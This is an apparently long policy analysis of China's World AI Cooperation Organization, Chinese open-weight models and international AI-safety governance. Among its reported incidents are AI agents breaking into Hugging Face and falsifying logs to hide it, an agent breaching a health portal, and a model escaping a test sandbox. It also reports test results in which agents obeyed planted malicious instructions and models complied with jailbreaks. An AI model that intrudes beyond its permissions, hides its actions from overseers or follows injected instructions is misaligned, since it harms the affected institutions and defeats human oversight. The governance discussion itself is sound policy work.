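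Including the one in Laos, China has at least three AI centres for Southeast Asia, under different ministries and regional governments. This is the best practical argument for an umbrella organisation. WAICO would be useful even if it only told a Cambodian official which centre to call.

### How widely people use Chinese models

Chinese open-weight models reach far more people than any of these centres. In autumn 2026, episode notes for the Trivium China Podcast, run by a consultancy that advises businesses on Chinese policy, put the Chinese share of derivative models on Hugging Face at roughly 70 per cent. Hugging Face is the main website where developers publish models, and a derivative is an existing model that someone has altered, for example by training it further on legal documents or compressing it to run on a laptop.

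The podcast's notes don't include the method behind the figure. It could cover every derivative on the site or only those from a recent month, and it may or may not include near-identical copies. Either way, it measures what developers choose to build on, not how many people use the result. A hobbyist who uploads ten compressed versions of one Chinese model may add ten to the count, while a hospital that runs a single unpublished copy for a million patients adds nothing.

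The OpenRouter count from June 2026, in which Chinese models were well ahead of American ones, comes closer to measuring use. But it covers only one marketplace and can include Chinese models that are not open-weight. WAICO's members care most about uses like a ministry in Senegal downloading a model to its own server, which neither measure would count.

Both figures show that Chinese models are very popular with developers who like to choose and adapt their own. Neither measures how popular the models are with governments or in the Global South. WAICO could easily find out by asking its members which models their public services run on. The answers would be more useful than another declaration about access, although some members might not want to give them.

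### Who pays for free models

In the CEIAS collection, Natixis economist Alicia García Herrero warns that these models may not stay popular if their makers can't make enough money from them. She still thinks China's strategy is coherent. American companies charge high prices for closed models, so Chinese companies can win users by releasing models that are nearly as good and that anyone can run. If enough countries adopt them, Chinese models become the default and American companies lose some of their power to set prices.

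García Herrero argues that the weakness is commercial. Once a company has spent heavily to train a model and published the weights, any other company with enough chips can offer the same model to customers. Competition then pushes the price down to not much more than the cost of running the model, and the developer has to match it, leaving little to pay for training the next one. She adds that competition within China is already so fierce that margins keep shrinking. Technology shares have fallen even as Chinese laboratories made advances, which she takes as a sign that investors doubt the profits will come.

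Her argument is persuasive about companies that only build models. It is weaker for a group like Alibaba, which can give away a model and charge for the cloud service that many customers will use to run it. The Chinese government could also fund model developers. The Trivium China Podcast says open-weight models have become a geopolitical position for China, so the government has a reason to keep those developers in business. Share prices reflect what investors expect, and investors have often been wrong about new technology.

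If Moonshot or DeepSeek stopped publishing weights, WAICO's members could keep using the copies they had already downloaded, but those copies would slowly fall behind newer models, and nobody would be obliged to fix faults in them. According to the podcast, a major security incident might lead Beijing to restrict releases, which would have the same effect. WAICO could partly protect its members by getting the Chinese suppliers it promotes to promise several years of releases and maintenance, but no public account of the agreement mentions such a promise.

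Blablová suggests that WAICO could also improve the models themselves by encouraging stricter testing, which she thinks could make AI safer worldwide. She cites studies that found some leading Chinese models easier to trick into unsafe answers than comparable Western ones. Suppliers may listen to WAICO's 38 member governments because they are customers deciding what to install.

### Four earlier organizations

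China has founded or led several international bodies in the past dozen years, and their records are a better guide to WAICO than the speeches at its opening. The World Data Organization in Beijing is the least useful of these because SESEC, which presents it as WAICO's counterpart, gives no members, votes, budget or results for it. The other three differ a good deal.

| Organization | Members | From signing to opening | Money for projects |
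|---|---|---|---|
| Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank | 57 founding states; 110 approved members by 2025 | 201 days, from June 2015 to January 2016 | $100 billion in authorized capital |
| World Internet Conference | About 100 companies, institutions and individuals when it became an organization in 2022 | No treaty between states | None to lend |
| International Organization for Mediation | 33 states at signing; 37 when it opened | 143 days, from May to October 2025 | None to lend |
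| WAICO | 29 states at signing; 38 by November 2026 | Still in preparation after 116 days | None announced |

The Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank is the success China would most like to repeat. The United States had doubts about its lending standards and stayed out, as did Japan, but Britain, Germany, France, Italy, Australia and South Korea joined. China has a little over a quarter of the votes, which lets it block the biggest decisions on its own because they need three-quarters. In its first year the bank lent about $1.7 billion, mostly alongside the World Bank and other established lenders. By 2025 it had approved more than $60 billion for over 300 projects.

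The bank's capital gave poorer members loans to apply for and richer members shares to own, with votes in proportion. A development bank borrows most of what it lends, and it can borrow cheaply only if investors trust its accounts and its choice of projects. So the bank had to adopt rules that outsiders would accept, whatever anyone in Beijing might have preferred. Once it had made loans that people could examine, the argument about its standards became much easier to settle.

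WAICO has no equivalent fund for members to draw on, and their contributions will presumably pay for staff and meetings. The gap is large given what AI costs. Brazil's national AI plan alone allocates about $4 billion, according to Jiang, partly for data centres and chip production. An AI organization could offer computing power instead, which would be almost as useful as money. If WAICO promised a set number of hours on a large cluster and allocated them by published rules, a researcher in Ethiopia would have something to apply for. Open-weight models can't serve as a benefit of membership, because anyone can already download them.

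Lack of capital does not fully explain why WAICO has no Western members. Relations between China and the West were much better in 2015, when Germany joined the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, than in 2026, and a Chinese AI bank might not attract Germany today either. But India also joined the infrastructure bank, becoming its second-largest shareholder despite its quarrels with China, and it has so far stayed out of WAICO. Money seems to explain at least some of the difference in membership.

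The World Internet Conference's work is closer to what WAICO might do from day to day. The conference began in 2014 as an annual event in the town of Wuzhen, where companies show their products and officials give speeches. At the first one, the organizers pushed a draft declaration under delegates' hotel-room doors late at night and asked for comments by morning. They dropped the declaration, which called for respect for internet sovereignty, after some delegates objected. The conference continued despite the embarrassment, and in 2022 it became a permanent organization with the head of China's internet regulator as chairman.

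The conference now publishes research too. Jiang cites a 2024 report on AI governance, which the conference issued with the Shanghai Academy of Social Sciences, to support the claim that the United States and Europe rarely mention help for poorer countries in discussions of AI. This is a modest example of influence without authority, because a later report repeats a claim the conference published. Both reports have Chinese authors, though, so the claim has not spread very far. The conference also has no member states, so it can't adopt a position on behalf of governments, as WAICO's Council could.

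The best precedent is the International Organization for Mediation in Hong Kong. Like WAICO, it was created by a treaty that China proposed, is based on Chinese territory and has a few dozen members, none in the G7. Indonesia, Pakistan, Laos, Cambodia and Serbia signed both treaties. Neither organization has capital, and governments can ignore both. WAICO would open on 6 December 2026 if it moved at the mediation body's pace, and on 2 February 2027 if it moved at the bank's. A further delay of a few months would mean little, since many members have slow parliaments.

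An organization like this is easier to open than to put to use. The Hong Kong mediation body has no work until both governments in a dispute agree to use it, and it has to persuade them case by case. WAICO will need a ministry with a problem, a supplier that can solve it and someone willing to pay. It has a plausible way to find the ministry and the supplier.

The money might come from a development bank. Zhu reported that in 2025 Dilma Rousseff, a former president of Brazil who heads the New Development Bank, said the bank would play an important role in giving the Global South access to AI tools and infrastructure. The BRICS countries founded the bank, which is based in Shanghai. If it or the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank agreed to finance data centres and software for projects arranged through WAICO, the organization could do without capital of its own. But Rousseff named no sum,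 and most WAICO members don't belong to her bank, so for now this is only a possibility.

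## Could it govern frontier risk?

To reduce frontier risk, someone has to find out what the few frontier developers' models can do and, if necessary, delay or stop a release. WAICO cannot do that now, and more staff alone would not enable it to. Helping hospitals in Kenya find good suppliers of X-ray software would not reduce this risk either. WAICO could still be useful after an accident, and it could help the many governments that run Chinese models test them.

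### What the job requires

Governing frontier risk takes at least seven things:

- The developers' home states must be members, because only they can give those companies orders.
- People outside the company need access to the model, preferably before release.
- Those people must be skilled evaluators. A model can have abilities that don't appear in ordinary use, and an amateur may miss them.
- Members have to agree on danger thresholds, such as a level of cyber ability above which a developer may not publish.
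- Companies must report serious incidents, including embarrassing ones.
- Someone must be able to verify that developers and governments do what they promised.
- A breach must have consequences, such as a fine or the loss of a market.

No international AI body has all seven, so WAICO could fall well short of the list and still be worth having.

The organization includes China, one of the two most important home states for frontier AI, but the other, the United States, is unlikely to join soon. President Trump opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of what his administration calls super intelligence, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The United States could attend as an observer, but it would take on no duties by doing so.

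Anyone can download an open-weight model, so a WAICO working group could test one without asking its maker, though only after its release. A closed American model would be harder to test. Evaluators could use the public service, but only with the company's filters in place. Even that might be difficult from Shanghai, since OpenAI and Anthropic restrict access in China, as ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026) noted.

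In November 2026, WAICO had no publicly known head or team of testers. China could lend it testers, and Kenya belongs to the safety-institute network, but most members have few people who can do this testing. The Council could adopt danger thresholds by a two-thirds vote. Most members don't make the models those thresholds would cover, which might be an advantage, because they have no developers of their own to protect.

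Incident reporting would have to start within each country. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, who follows Chinese technology policy at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, described the steps needed for a warning channel between Washington and Beijing. Each government would first need a domestic system that requires major AI companies to report serious incidents. The two would then have to agree how serious an incident must be before one tells the other, and they would probably need technical staff for the job. WAICO would need the same steps among 38 states, and no public account of its agreement mentions any duty to report.

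Testers who examined an open-weight model before its release can fairly easily verify one narrow point, that the published file is the same model. For a closed model, they would need people inside the company, or at least access to its records. Anthropic has advocated independent monitors inside AI companies, but China has not proposed them, according to *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, a Reuters report published in The Standard. If Beijing doesn't want its own monitors stationed in Chinese laboratories, it is unlikely to let WAICO's inspectors in.

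WAICO has no known power to punish a company or a member. Its members could refuse to buy a company's products, but they can already do that without WAICO.

The Council could therefore create evaluators, thresholds and a voluntary reporting system if enough members wanted them. Compulsory inspection and penalties would almost certainly need a new treaty or a major amendment to this one, and would affect Chinese companies first.

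### An American laboratory's agents cause harm abroad

In July 2026, nearly 700 AI agents built with OpenAI's models broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face during a safety exercise. (An agent is a system that plans and carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision.) The agents tried to hide what they had done by falsifying logs, according to the Reuters report that VOA cites. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal.

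Suppose the portal had belonged to Kenya's health ministry and WAICO was already open. The ministry would first have to learn of the breach. It might notice strange traffic on its own servers, or hear from OpenAI, the US government or a journalist. OpenAI would have no duty to tell WAICO.

The ministry would then want to know what the agents had touched and whether they were still there. WAICO could help with this. According to The Standard, Hugging Face said it analysed the July intrusion with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.AI, because more tightly restricted American models had proved less useful for the forensic work. A small emergency team in Shanghai could keep such a model ready, help Kenya's engineers search their servers, and tell the other 37 members what traces to look for. This would require perhaps a dozen good engineers and a phone line staffed at night,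 but no power over OpenAI.

Kenya's servers would hold only some of the information, though. The agents' instructions, the records of their reasoning and the evidence of who noticed what and when would be on OpenAI's machines in the United States. The Council could pass a resolution asking for them, but OpenAI could decline. Kenya might do better by asking alone, since the American government would probably rather answer a friendly country than an organization based in Shanghai.

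WAICO's members could also threaten to stop buying from OpenAI. But the company already restricts access in China, by far the most populous member, so a boycott over an accident in Kenya would mainly hurt users in countries like Brazil and Indonesia, who would lose tools they rely on.

The case would be far more dangerous if the agents broke into a Chinese power grid instead. In a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, researcher Christopher LaRoche wrote that it is unclear how either government would assure the other that "a deliberate attack was not underway". In the first hours, Beijing would need to hear from someone in Washington with the authority to explain. WAICO would be the wrong channel for this because the United States is not a member.

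Australia has stayed outside WAICO and is talking to Beijing directly. In November the two countries agreed to set up a dialogue on the safety, governance and uses of AI, according to UDN's *大陸澳洲共建AI對話機制*.

### What China says about frontier risk

Governing a dangerous Chinese model would depend almost entirely on Beijing, whose public position has become much more detailed since the 2025 Action Plan. On 14 September 2026, the national standards committee TC260 released the third version of its safety framework. TC260 is also named on the standard that makes developers filter political material from training data. According to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), the framework has had a new version every year since 2024, and specialist institutes, researchers and companies drafted this one under the cyberspace regulator's guidance.

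TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) says in its preface that AI already shows a self-accelerating tendency, with models that optimize and recursively improve themselves, and that people need to watch whether the speed and direction of this process will go beyond human prediction and control. One of the framework's five principles includes preventing loss of control, and the longest of its three appendices covers the risks of agents. The framework includes an English translation, so TC260 presumably wanted foreigners to read it.

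The drafters recognize that an advanced system might obtain resources, copy itself and seek power, according to Outlook India's *AI 'Breaking Loose'*. *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, on the Korean site OhmyNews, describes five grades of risk and a set of rules for agents that resemble a personnel department's rules for staff. Each agent gets its own identity and only the permissions it needs. A human approves its high-risk actions, and the operator cancels its credentials when it is retired.

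A government worried about frontier risk would find much more here than in the Action Plan. China could propose the five grades as a first draft of WAICO's danger thresholds.

Other parts of the document would be hard for Washington to accept. According to OhmyNews, it lists some countries' export controls as a safety risk of AI itself, because they cut off supplies, and its criteria for trustworthy AI include respect for national sovereignty and a right not to be forced to take sides. It also covers illegal information that threatens the state's ideological security. A WAICO standard based on the whole document would combine sensible rules for agents with a complaint about American chip policy and a justification for censorship.

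The framework is also guidance rather than law. Wen Yuheng of the China University of Political Science and Law told the Chinese television programme *News 1+1* that regulators can measure companies against it. China is also preparing firmer rules. According to The Standard, its cyberspace regulator, economic planner and industry ministry named "operational loss of control" as a security risk in May and told developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents. China has begun drafting a compulsory national safety standard for agents. Brian Tse, who heads the safety research group Concordia AI, said it would be the first of its kind in the world.

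Beijing does not accept that frontier AI development should slow down. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for a slowdown in a September 2026 essay. He also wanted the United States to keep restricting China's access to the best chips, while admitting that any worldwide slowdown would need Chinese cooperation. China's foreign ministry replied that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance, according to ABC News. The state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook".

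Much of this anger comes from the chip restrictions. A slowdown that left them in place could lock China into second place, and few governments would agree to that. Kendra Schaefer, who studies technology policy at Trivium, similarly argues on the Trivium China Podcast that Beijing takes AI risk seriously but won't accept that its own progress is the problem.

Chinese experts repeated the objection after Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman published new appeals for caution on 30 November. At a forum in Hong Kong that week, Gao Wen, a member of China's national AI advisory committee, said that development comes first, according to *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı*, an article on the Turkish technology site DonanımHaber. He would restrict only systems that could exceed their design limits or change their own goals. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University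 said there that recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build better AI, had already begun.

Gong Ke, who runs a Chinese institute for AI strategy, suggested treating AI like civil aviation, with safety standards and mandatory incident reporting. This is a good model for the accident in Kenya. The country where an airliner crashes normally leads the investigation, and the countries that designed and built the plane take part. The system works because nearly every state, including those that build the planes, belongs to the same UN aviation agency. WAICO could copy the procedure, but it couldn't bring the American manufacturer into the investigation.

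Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, gave a different reason for Chinese calm. He wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to meet the "type of risk" that American companies were debating. Developers in China "may need to speed up their pace" before they could "also feel the risks", he said, according to a Reuters report quoted in Catherine Thorbecke's column *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, though he also acknowledged a need for balance. If he is right about the gap, Beijing has less to fear from its own companies for now, and so less reason to accept outside limits on them. But speeding up to feel the risks is an odd way to prepare for them, and Thorbecke reasonably calls acceleration the wrong answer for both China and the United States.

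China also has a counterpart to the Western safety institutes, the China AI Safety and Development Association, which its founders presented in Paris in February 2025. It is a coalition of existing bodies, including Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, so it can speak for Chinese researchers abroad. But it has no large testing staff of its own, unlike Britain's institute, which is a single government office. WAICO could ask its members for evaluators.

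When officials discuss loss of control, though, they tend to mention other forums. On 15 September the foreign ministry's Guo Jiakun called for stronger safeguards to stop AI "getting out of control". He said no country or company could find effective solutions alone, and he backed a leading role for the UN, according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026). He did not mention WAICO in the quoted remarks, although 37 states had signed its agreement by then.

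### What tests of Chinese models have found

Evaluators can test Xu's doubt directly, and the American government tried to in September 2025. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation compared three models from DeepSeek with four from OpenAI and Anthropic on 19 benchmarks. The American models did better on almost all of them. The gap was widest in software engineering and cyber, where the best American model solved over 20 per cent more tasks than the best DeepSeek model.

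The centre also tested safeguards. In one test, it gave agents an ordinary job and planted malicious instructions in the material they had to read. Agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely than the American ones to follow those instructions, and some sent phishing emails or ran malware in the simulation. In the other test, the centre made openly malicious requests using a common jailbreak, wording meant to get round a model's refusals. The DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of the requests, and the American reference models with 8 per cent.

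Those numbers come from a government that competes with China, and the models are now more than a year old. The margin on the jailbreak test is too large to dismiss as a difference of judgment, but it reflects DeepSeek's models in 2025 and may not apply to the newest models from DeepSeek or other Chinese companies.

China can run such tests itself. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory assessed Chinese and American models against two sets of limits, a yellow line for early warning and a red line for intolerable danger. It found that no model had crossed a red line, or even the yellow line for cyberattacks. These results are also dated, and a state-backed laboratory may hesitate to fail a model from a company the state favors. Still, China, WAICO's host, already has a worked example of danger thresholds.

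Newer evidence of trouble came in August 2026, when Moonshot's Kimi K3 escaped from a sandbox, the closed environment in which testers run a model. The sources disagree about whose test it was. The Standard says the sandbox belonged to Britain's AI Security Institute, while Thorbecke credits the finding to an American company, Frontier Security. Both could be right if the company was using the institute's software. The incident counts against Xu's argument, because he thought Chinese developers might be too far behind to face this kind of risk.

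In November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, went further, saying people were already using "dangerous" Chinese models in cyberattacks, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The article contains no examples or numbers, and Bessent was arguing at the time for keeping America's lead.

For an open-weight model, capability matters more than the refusal rate, because a user who has downloaded the weights can train the refusals away in private. The developer can't then tighten filters or ban the user, as a company serving a closed model can. Once published, a Chinese model with excellent safeguards and strong cyber capabilities would therefore be more dangerous than a weak model that never refuses a request.

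### A Chinese company prepares to publish a dangerous model

Suppose a Chinese company finishes a model that can find and exploit software flaws well enough to let an unskilled person attack a bank or a hospital. The company plans to publish the model's weights in a month.

On paper, WAICO is better placed here than in the American case, because China, the company's home state, is a member and hosts the headquarters. But nothing public suggests that either the company or the Chinese government would have to tell the Secretariat about the model, so WAICO might first learn of it from a launch announcement.

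If a worried member learned of the planned release in time, it could ask the Council for a discussion. China has no veto, so 26 of 38 members could formally ask the company to wait. The request would have some force because it would embarrass Beijing. But those 26 governments would have to vote against the country that hosts them and offers them training. Some would also want the model, because a model that finds flaws can help a poor country's ministries repair them. Even if the vote succeeded, the company could still publish the model.

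A more promising approach would be for WAICO to ask the company to give its members' cyber-defence teams a few weeks of early access. The teams would use the model to look for security holes in their own hospitals and power networks, and the company would publish the model only after they had time to fix the worst ones. The company might agree, since these members' governments are its customers. WAICO would need evaluators whom the company trusts with the weights, and the company would have to admit that its product is dangerous.

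Only the Chinese government could stop the release, and it has reasons both to do so and to allow it. Its state security minister, Chen Yixin, wrote in September that advanced American models such as Anthropic's Mythos could pose serious risks to China's critical infrastructure, The Standard reported. A Chinese model with similar abilities would threaten the same infrastructure, and anyone could download it. But open-weight models have become one of China's main sources of influence abroad, and the company's domestic rivals may be only weeks behind.

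According to the presenter of *News 1+1*, Framework 3.0 includes prohibitions on how people download and use open-source models. A rule about use can deter a company in Shenzhen, but not a criminal gang in another country that downloads a model on the day of its release.

Nobody can take the model back once it is published, but WAICO could still warn its members, circulate fixes as engineers found them and send help to the worst affected. This would be the same emergency work as in the Kenyan case, but probably on a much larger scale.

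Members might not get the full facts, either. According to the notes for the Trivium China Podcast, China's conduct over COVID-19 suggests that it would withhold information after a major AI security incident. That prediction rests on one case, and the government may have learned from it. But an incident-reporting system in Shanghai would depend most on Chinese openness, because most of the relevant companies in WAICO's member countries are Chinese.

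### Testing by the people who use the models

WAICO has a better chance of governing the risks that its members face as customers. Veronika Blablová suggests that it could encourage stricter testing of Chinese models. It could do this without any power over developers if its members agreed on what to test before they buy.

The Council could set up a working group to write a standard set of tests. These might include the planted-instruction test that the American centre used, because a ministry that lets an agent read its email needs to know the result. The group could translate the tests into languages such as Portuguese, Swahili and Indonesian, since safeguards often work worse in languages with little training data. Each ministry could then run the tests on its own copy of a model and require a minimum score in its tenders. A Chinese supplier that failed in ten countries would have a strong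 commercial reason to improve.

This would be cheap compared with data centres. It would also give members people who can examine models from any country, and such people are scarce in most of the Global South. The tests would have to be public to do much good. China could object to publishing bad results, but it could not block publication alone.

Better safeguards mostly protect honest users from accidents and from attacks on their own systems. They do not stop a hostile user who trains the refusals out of a downloaded model. So the hopeful case is convincing about making AI in public services safer, but less so about preventing a catastrophe.

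Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in physics for his work on neural networks, offered a more ambitious idea at the Shanghai conference where Li Qiang proposed WAICO in July 2025. He suggested an international community of safety institutes that would study how to train AI systems not to want to take over. He argued that countries will not cooperate on matters such as cyberattacks, where they target one another, but that no government wants AI to take control from people. He pointed out that even the United States and the Soviet Union worked together to avoid nuclear war.

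Hinton thinks the methods for making an AI system benevolent may be largely separate from those for making it more intelligent, and his proposal depends on this guess. If he is right, a laboratory could share its safety methods and keep the others secret, so rivals could cooperate without helping each other get ahead. If the two kinds of method are closely connected, as they may be in research on a model's inner workings, sharing any useful safety result would also help rivals build more intelligent systems.

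WAICO could pay for this kind of research far more easily than it could inspect a laboratory. It could offer fellowships, publish the findings and bring Kenyan or Brazilian researchers into a field that has hardly any of them. American scientists could take part as individuals even if their government stayed away. But the researchers would need to work on the most capable models, and they would need the companies' permission to work on the American ones. Hinton was also asking for research into an unsolved problem, which an organization could do very well without governing anyone.

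### The talks between Washington and Beijing

At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, the United States and China, the two governments that can give orders to most frontier developers, agreed to start a new round of talks on AI safety. Former American officials said the talks could give Washington insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities, according to Vincent Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*. China therefore has as good a reason to be careful about what it says as the United States has to attend.

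On 20 September, Bessent proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials in New York. The two sides kept chip export controls out of the talks, according to Ana-Maria Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026). China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) presented the AI discussions as part of wider trade consultations. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) reported that the two countries agreed to establish an AI dialogue and a communication channel for incidents during Xi's state visit to Washington later that week, with the next round in November. The White House calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Ben Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

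American and Chinese officials have met at least once to discuss AI, but sources disagree on which meeting was the dialogue's first session. *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, in the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News, treats the September talks between Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng as the first, and says that both governments confirmed the next for 27 November. According to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*, the American administration described the November meeting as the inaugural one. No source confirms that the November meeting took place, and no result from it is known.

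Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reported that Xi called for closer coordination against AI safety risks and for AI to always stay under human control. Bessent said afterwards that the two presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA points out that neither government put this in a written statement, so an official trying to hold the other side to it would have only Bessent's account.

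The agenda for the US-China dialogue is closer to frontier risk than any known plan for WAICO. Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for "evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). He had said earlier that the talks might cover uncontrollable agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups.

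Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), a social media account connected with Chinese state television, went into more detail in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*. It said the governments should define a major risk and a serious loss of control, and settle which incidents to report, how quickly, with what information, and what happens if one side fails to report. It proposed all this for the talks with Washington, even though China could propose the same things in its own AI organization.

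Gilad Abiri, in an opinion article for Caixin on 24 November, argued that the governments should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Such an agreement would be directly relevant to the dangerous open-weight model. China could order its company to wait, and the United States could do the same with its own companies if Congress or the president created the power to do so.

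The talks are still a long way from producing one. Neither government has publicly defined an "incident". Stephen Wu, an investor quoted by The Straits Times, asked whether the word would cover a stolen model or a market crash, and who would sit at each end of the line. Thorbecke recalls that during the spy-balloon crisis of 2023, the Pentagon tried to use an existing crisis line and Beijing declined the call. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips. Kyle Chan of Brookings thinks a grand bargain or an AI arms control treaty is very unlikely for the foreseeable future. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that the September results may already be close to the most the relationship can bear.

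The dialogue has no inspectors or penalties, so it also fails much of the list. Its advantage over WAICO is that each participant can act on what it hears. If an American official warned his Chinese counterpart that a model was about to help people attack banks, the Chinese government could order the company to stop that afternoon. WAICO's Secretariat could give the same warning, but it would have to rely on the Chinese government to act.

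But two governments cannot report on behalf of the countries where much of the harm might happen. Kenya's health ministry, for example, would not be on a direct line between Washington and Beijing, and neither government has promised to pass on a warning. Yuyuan Tantian also wanted more countries to be heard in these discussions, and WAICO could help with that with little effort. If the two powers agree on what counts as a serious incident, the Secretariat could ask its members to report in the same terms, and could press China to share with them any warning it receives from the United States.

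## Does it compete with the G7 and the safety institutes?

Kenya signed the WAICO agreement in July 2026 and stayed in the Western-led network of safety institutes. So far it has not had to choose between them. That could mean the two don't compete, or only that WAICO has not yet done anything to force a choice.

Many observers assume WAICO is a rival to another group, but they disagree about which one. TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) reports that analysts describe it as a body for developing countries outside Western frameworks such as the G7 process, though an organization can exist outside the G7 without competing with it. UA.News, citing the South China Morning Post, reports that people see WAICO as a competitor to Pax Silica, the American-led supply-chain coalition.

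### When two institutions compete

In *Contested multilateralism*, the political scientists Julia Morse and Robert Keohane (2014) set three conditions for calling one institution a challenge to another. An institution must already exist, with a mission and established rules. A coalition unhappy with that institution must move its efforts elsewhere. And the challenger's rules or practices must conflict with the existing ones or significantly modify them.

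A coalition can take an issue to another existing body where it expects to do better, which Morse and Keohane call regime shifting. In the 1980s, American companies wanted stronger patent protection abroad, but every country had one vote in the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), and developing countries wanted weaker standards for themselves. The United States and other rich countries therefore moved the subject to the world trade negotiations. Developing countries expected to discuss little more than counterfeit goods. They eventually accepted TRIPS, a 1994 agreement that set minimum intellectual property standards members can enforce through trade disputes, because they would have lost the benefits of lower tariffs if they had refused. WIPO then struggled for years to stay relevant.

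A coalition can also found a rival body, which Morse and Keohane call competitive regime creation. One of their examples is the International Renewable Energy Agency. Germany, Denmark and Spain promoted it because they thought the International Energy Agency, which only OECD members can join, neglected wind and solar power. The new agency admits any state, and the older one later signed a partnership with it. This may be the closest precedent for WAICO, and the two agencies have coexisted on fairly friendly terms.

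China took AI capacity-building to the UN General Assembly in 2024 and proposed its own organization a year later. Morse and Keohane note that a coalition may try an existing forum, find it unsatisfactory and then build a new one. China has never said that the UN disappointed it, so applying that part of the pattern to China is a guess.

The patent case also shows that a challenger's strength comes from what countries would lose by staying out. Poor countries followed the issue into the trade talks because they needed to keep their access to rich markets. WAICO has less leverage, since a state that ignores it gives up only some meetings and perhaps some training.

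WAICO easily meets the condition about dissatisfaction, and Western-led groups with established practices exist. But WAICO had adopted no rules by November 2026, so it has none that conflict with theirs yet. An organization can take work from another long before their rules conflict, so four plainer tests are useful: whether WAICO does the same task as a Western-led group, whether it recruits the same states, whether a government could follow both sets of rules, and whether WAICO draws money, staff or attention away from those groups.

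### The G7's code and the OECD's partnership

The G7 began its Hiroshima process in May 2023, when its leaders met in that Japanese city. In October they endorsed principles and a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. The code lists 11 actions, such as testing models for risks, publicly reporting their limits, sharing information about incidents and securing systems against theft.

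For more than a year, outsiders had no easy way to compare how companies were applying the G7's code of conduct. In February 2025 the OECD opened a reporting framework in which companies answer a seven-section questionnaire and the OECD publishes their answers. Twenty organizations took part in the first round, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, but no major Chinese developer did. The public can now roughly compare how several leading American developers say they handle risk, and WAICO has nothing similar from any developer. However, companies can decline to take part, the OECD does not audit the answers, and there is no penalty for a poor answer.

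Governments outside the G7 can join a Friends Group, which had 49 countries and regions when Japan launched it in May 2024. Members declare their support and attend meetings, but the G7 writes the texts. A small state has a larger formal role in WAICO because it can vote in the Council.

The Hiroshima process deals with how companies build advanced models, while WAICO's priorities concern how poorer countries obtain and use AI, so the two overlap very little. The G7 has since moved somewhat towards WAICO's subject. At the June 2025 summit in Kananaskis, Canada, G7 leaders issued a statement on AI and prosperity. It dealt mainly with adoption by businesses and public services, but the leaders also promised to work with developing countries on the digital divide.

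The Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) is closer to WAICO, which SESEC calls a counterpart to GPAI oriented toward developing countries. Canada and France proposed GPAI, and 15 founding members launched it in June 2020. The first Trump administration had hesitated to join because it feared regulation. When it decided to join, Michael Kratsios, then the American chief technology officer, presented membership as a way to counter China. So rivalry with China was part of the case for a Western AI group five years before Li Qiang proposed WAICO.

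GPAI merged with the OECD's AI programme in July 2024 to form a partnership of 44 countries. Members commit to the OECD's AI principles, including respect for human rights and democratic values. The partnership runs expert projects, and the OECD keeps a large database of national AI policies and a monitor that collects press reports of AI incidents. A Senegalese official could use all of this, and much of it is free online. But the partnership does not offer what many poorer governments want most, such as cheap computing power or thousands of training places. WAICO aims to fill this gap but has not done so either.

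### The safety-institute network

Of the Western-led groups, the network does the work closest to frontier risk. The UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Together they work out how governments and outside evaluators should test models.

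Their first joint exercise, in October and November 2024, was modest. American, British and Singaporean teams tested Llama-3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta, on three public benchmarks, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, as the group was then called. The benchmarks cover school mathematics, reading comprehension and general knowledge in several languages, so none measures a dangerous ability. The teams wanted to compare methods. They met weekly, recorded choices such as how much randomness to allow in the model's answers, and ran the tests on two platforms.

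A danger threshold is useless if two laboratories can test the same model and disagree about whether the model exceeds it.

Later exercises came closer to real risks. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), from the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, describes one led by Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom on how well models follow safety rules in different languages. Kenya took part, and the languages included Kiswahili. The same three countries led an exercise on AI agents in July 2025. It covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity, according to the department's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025).

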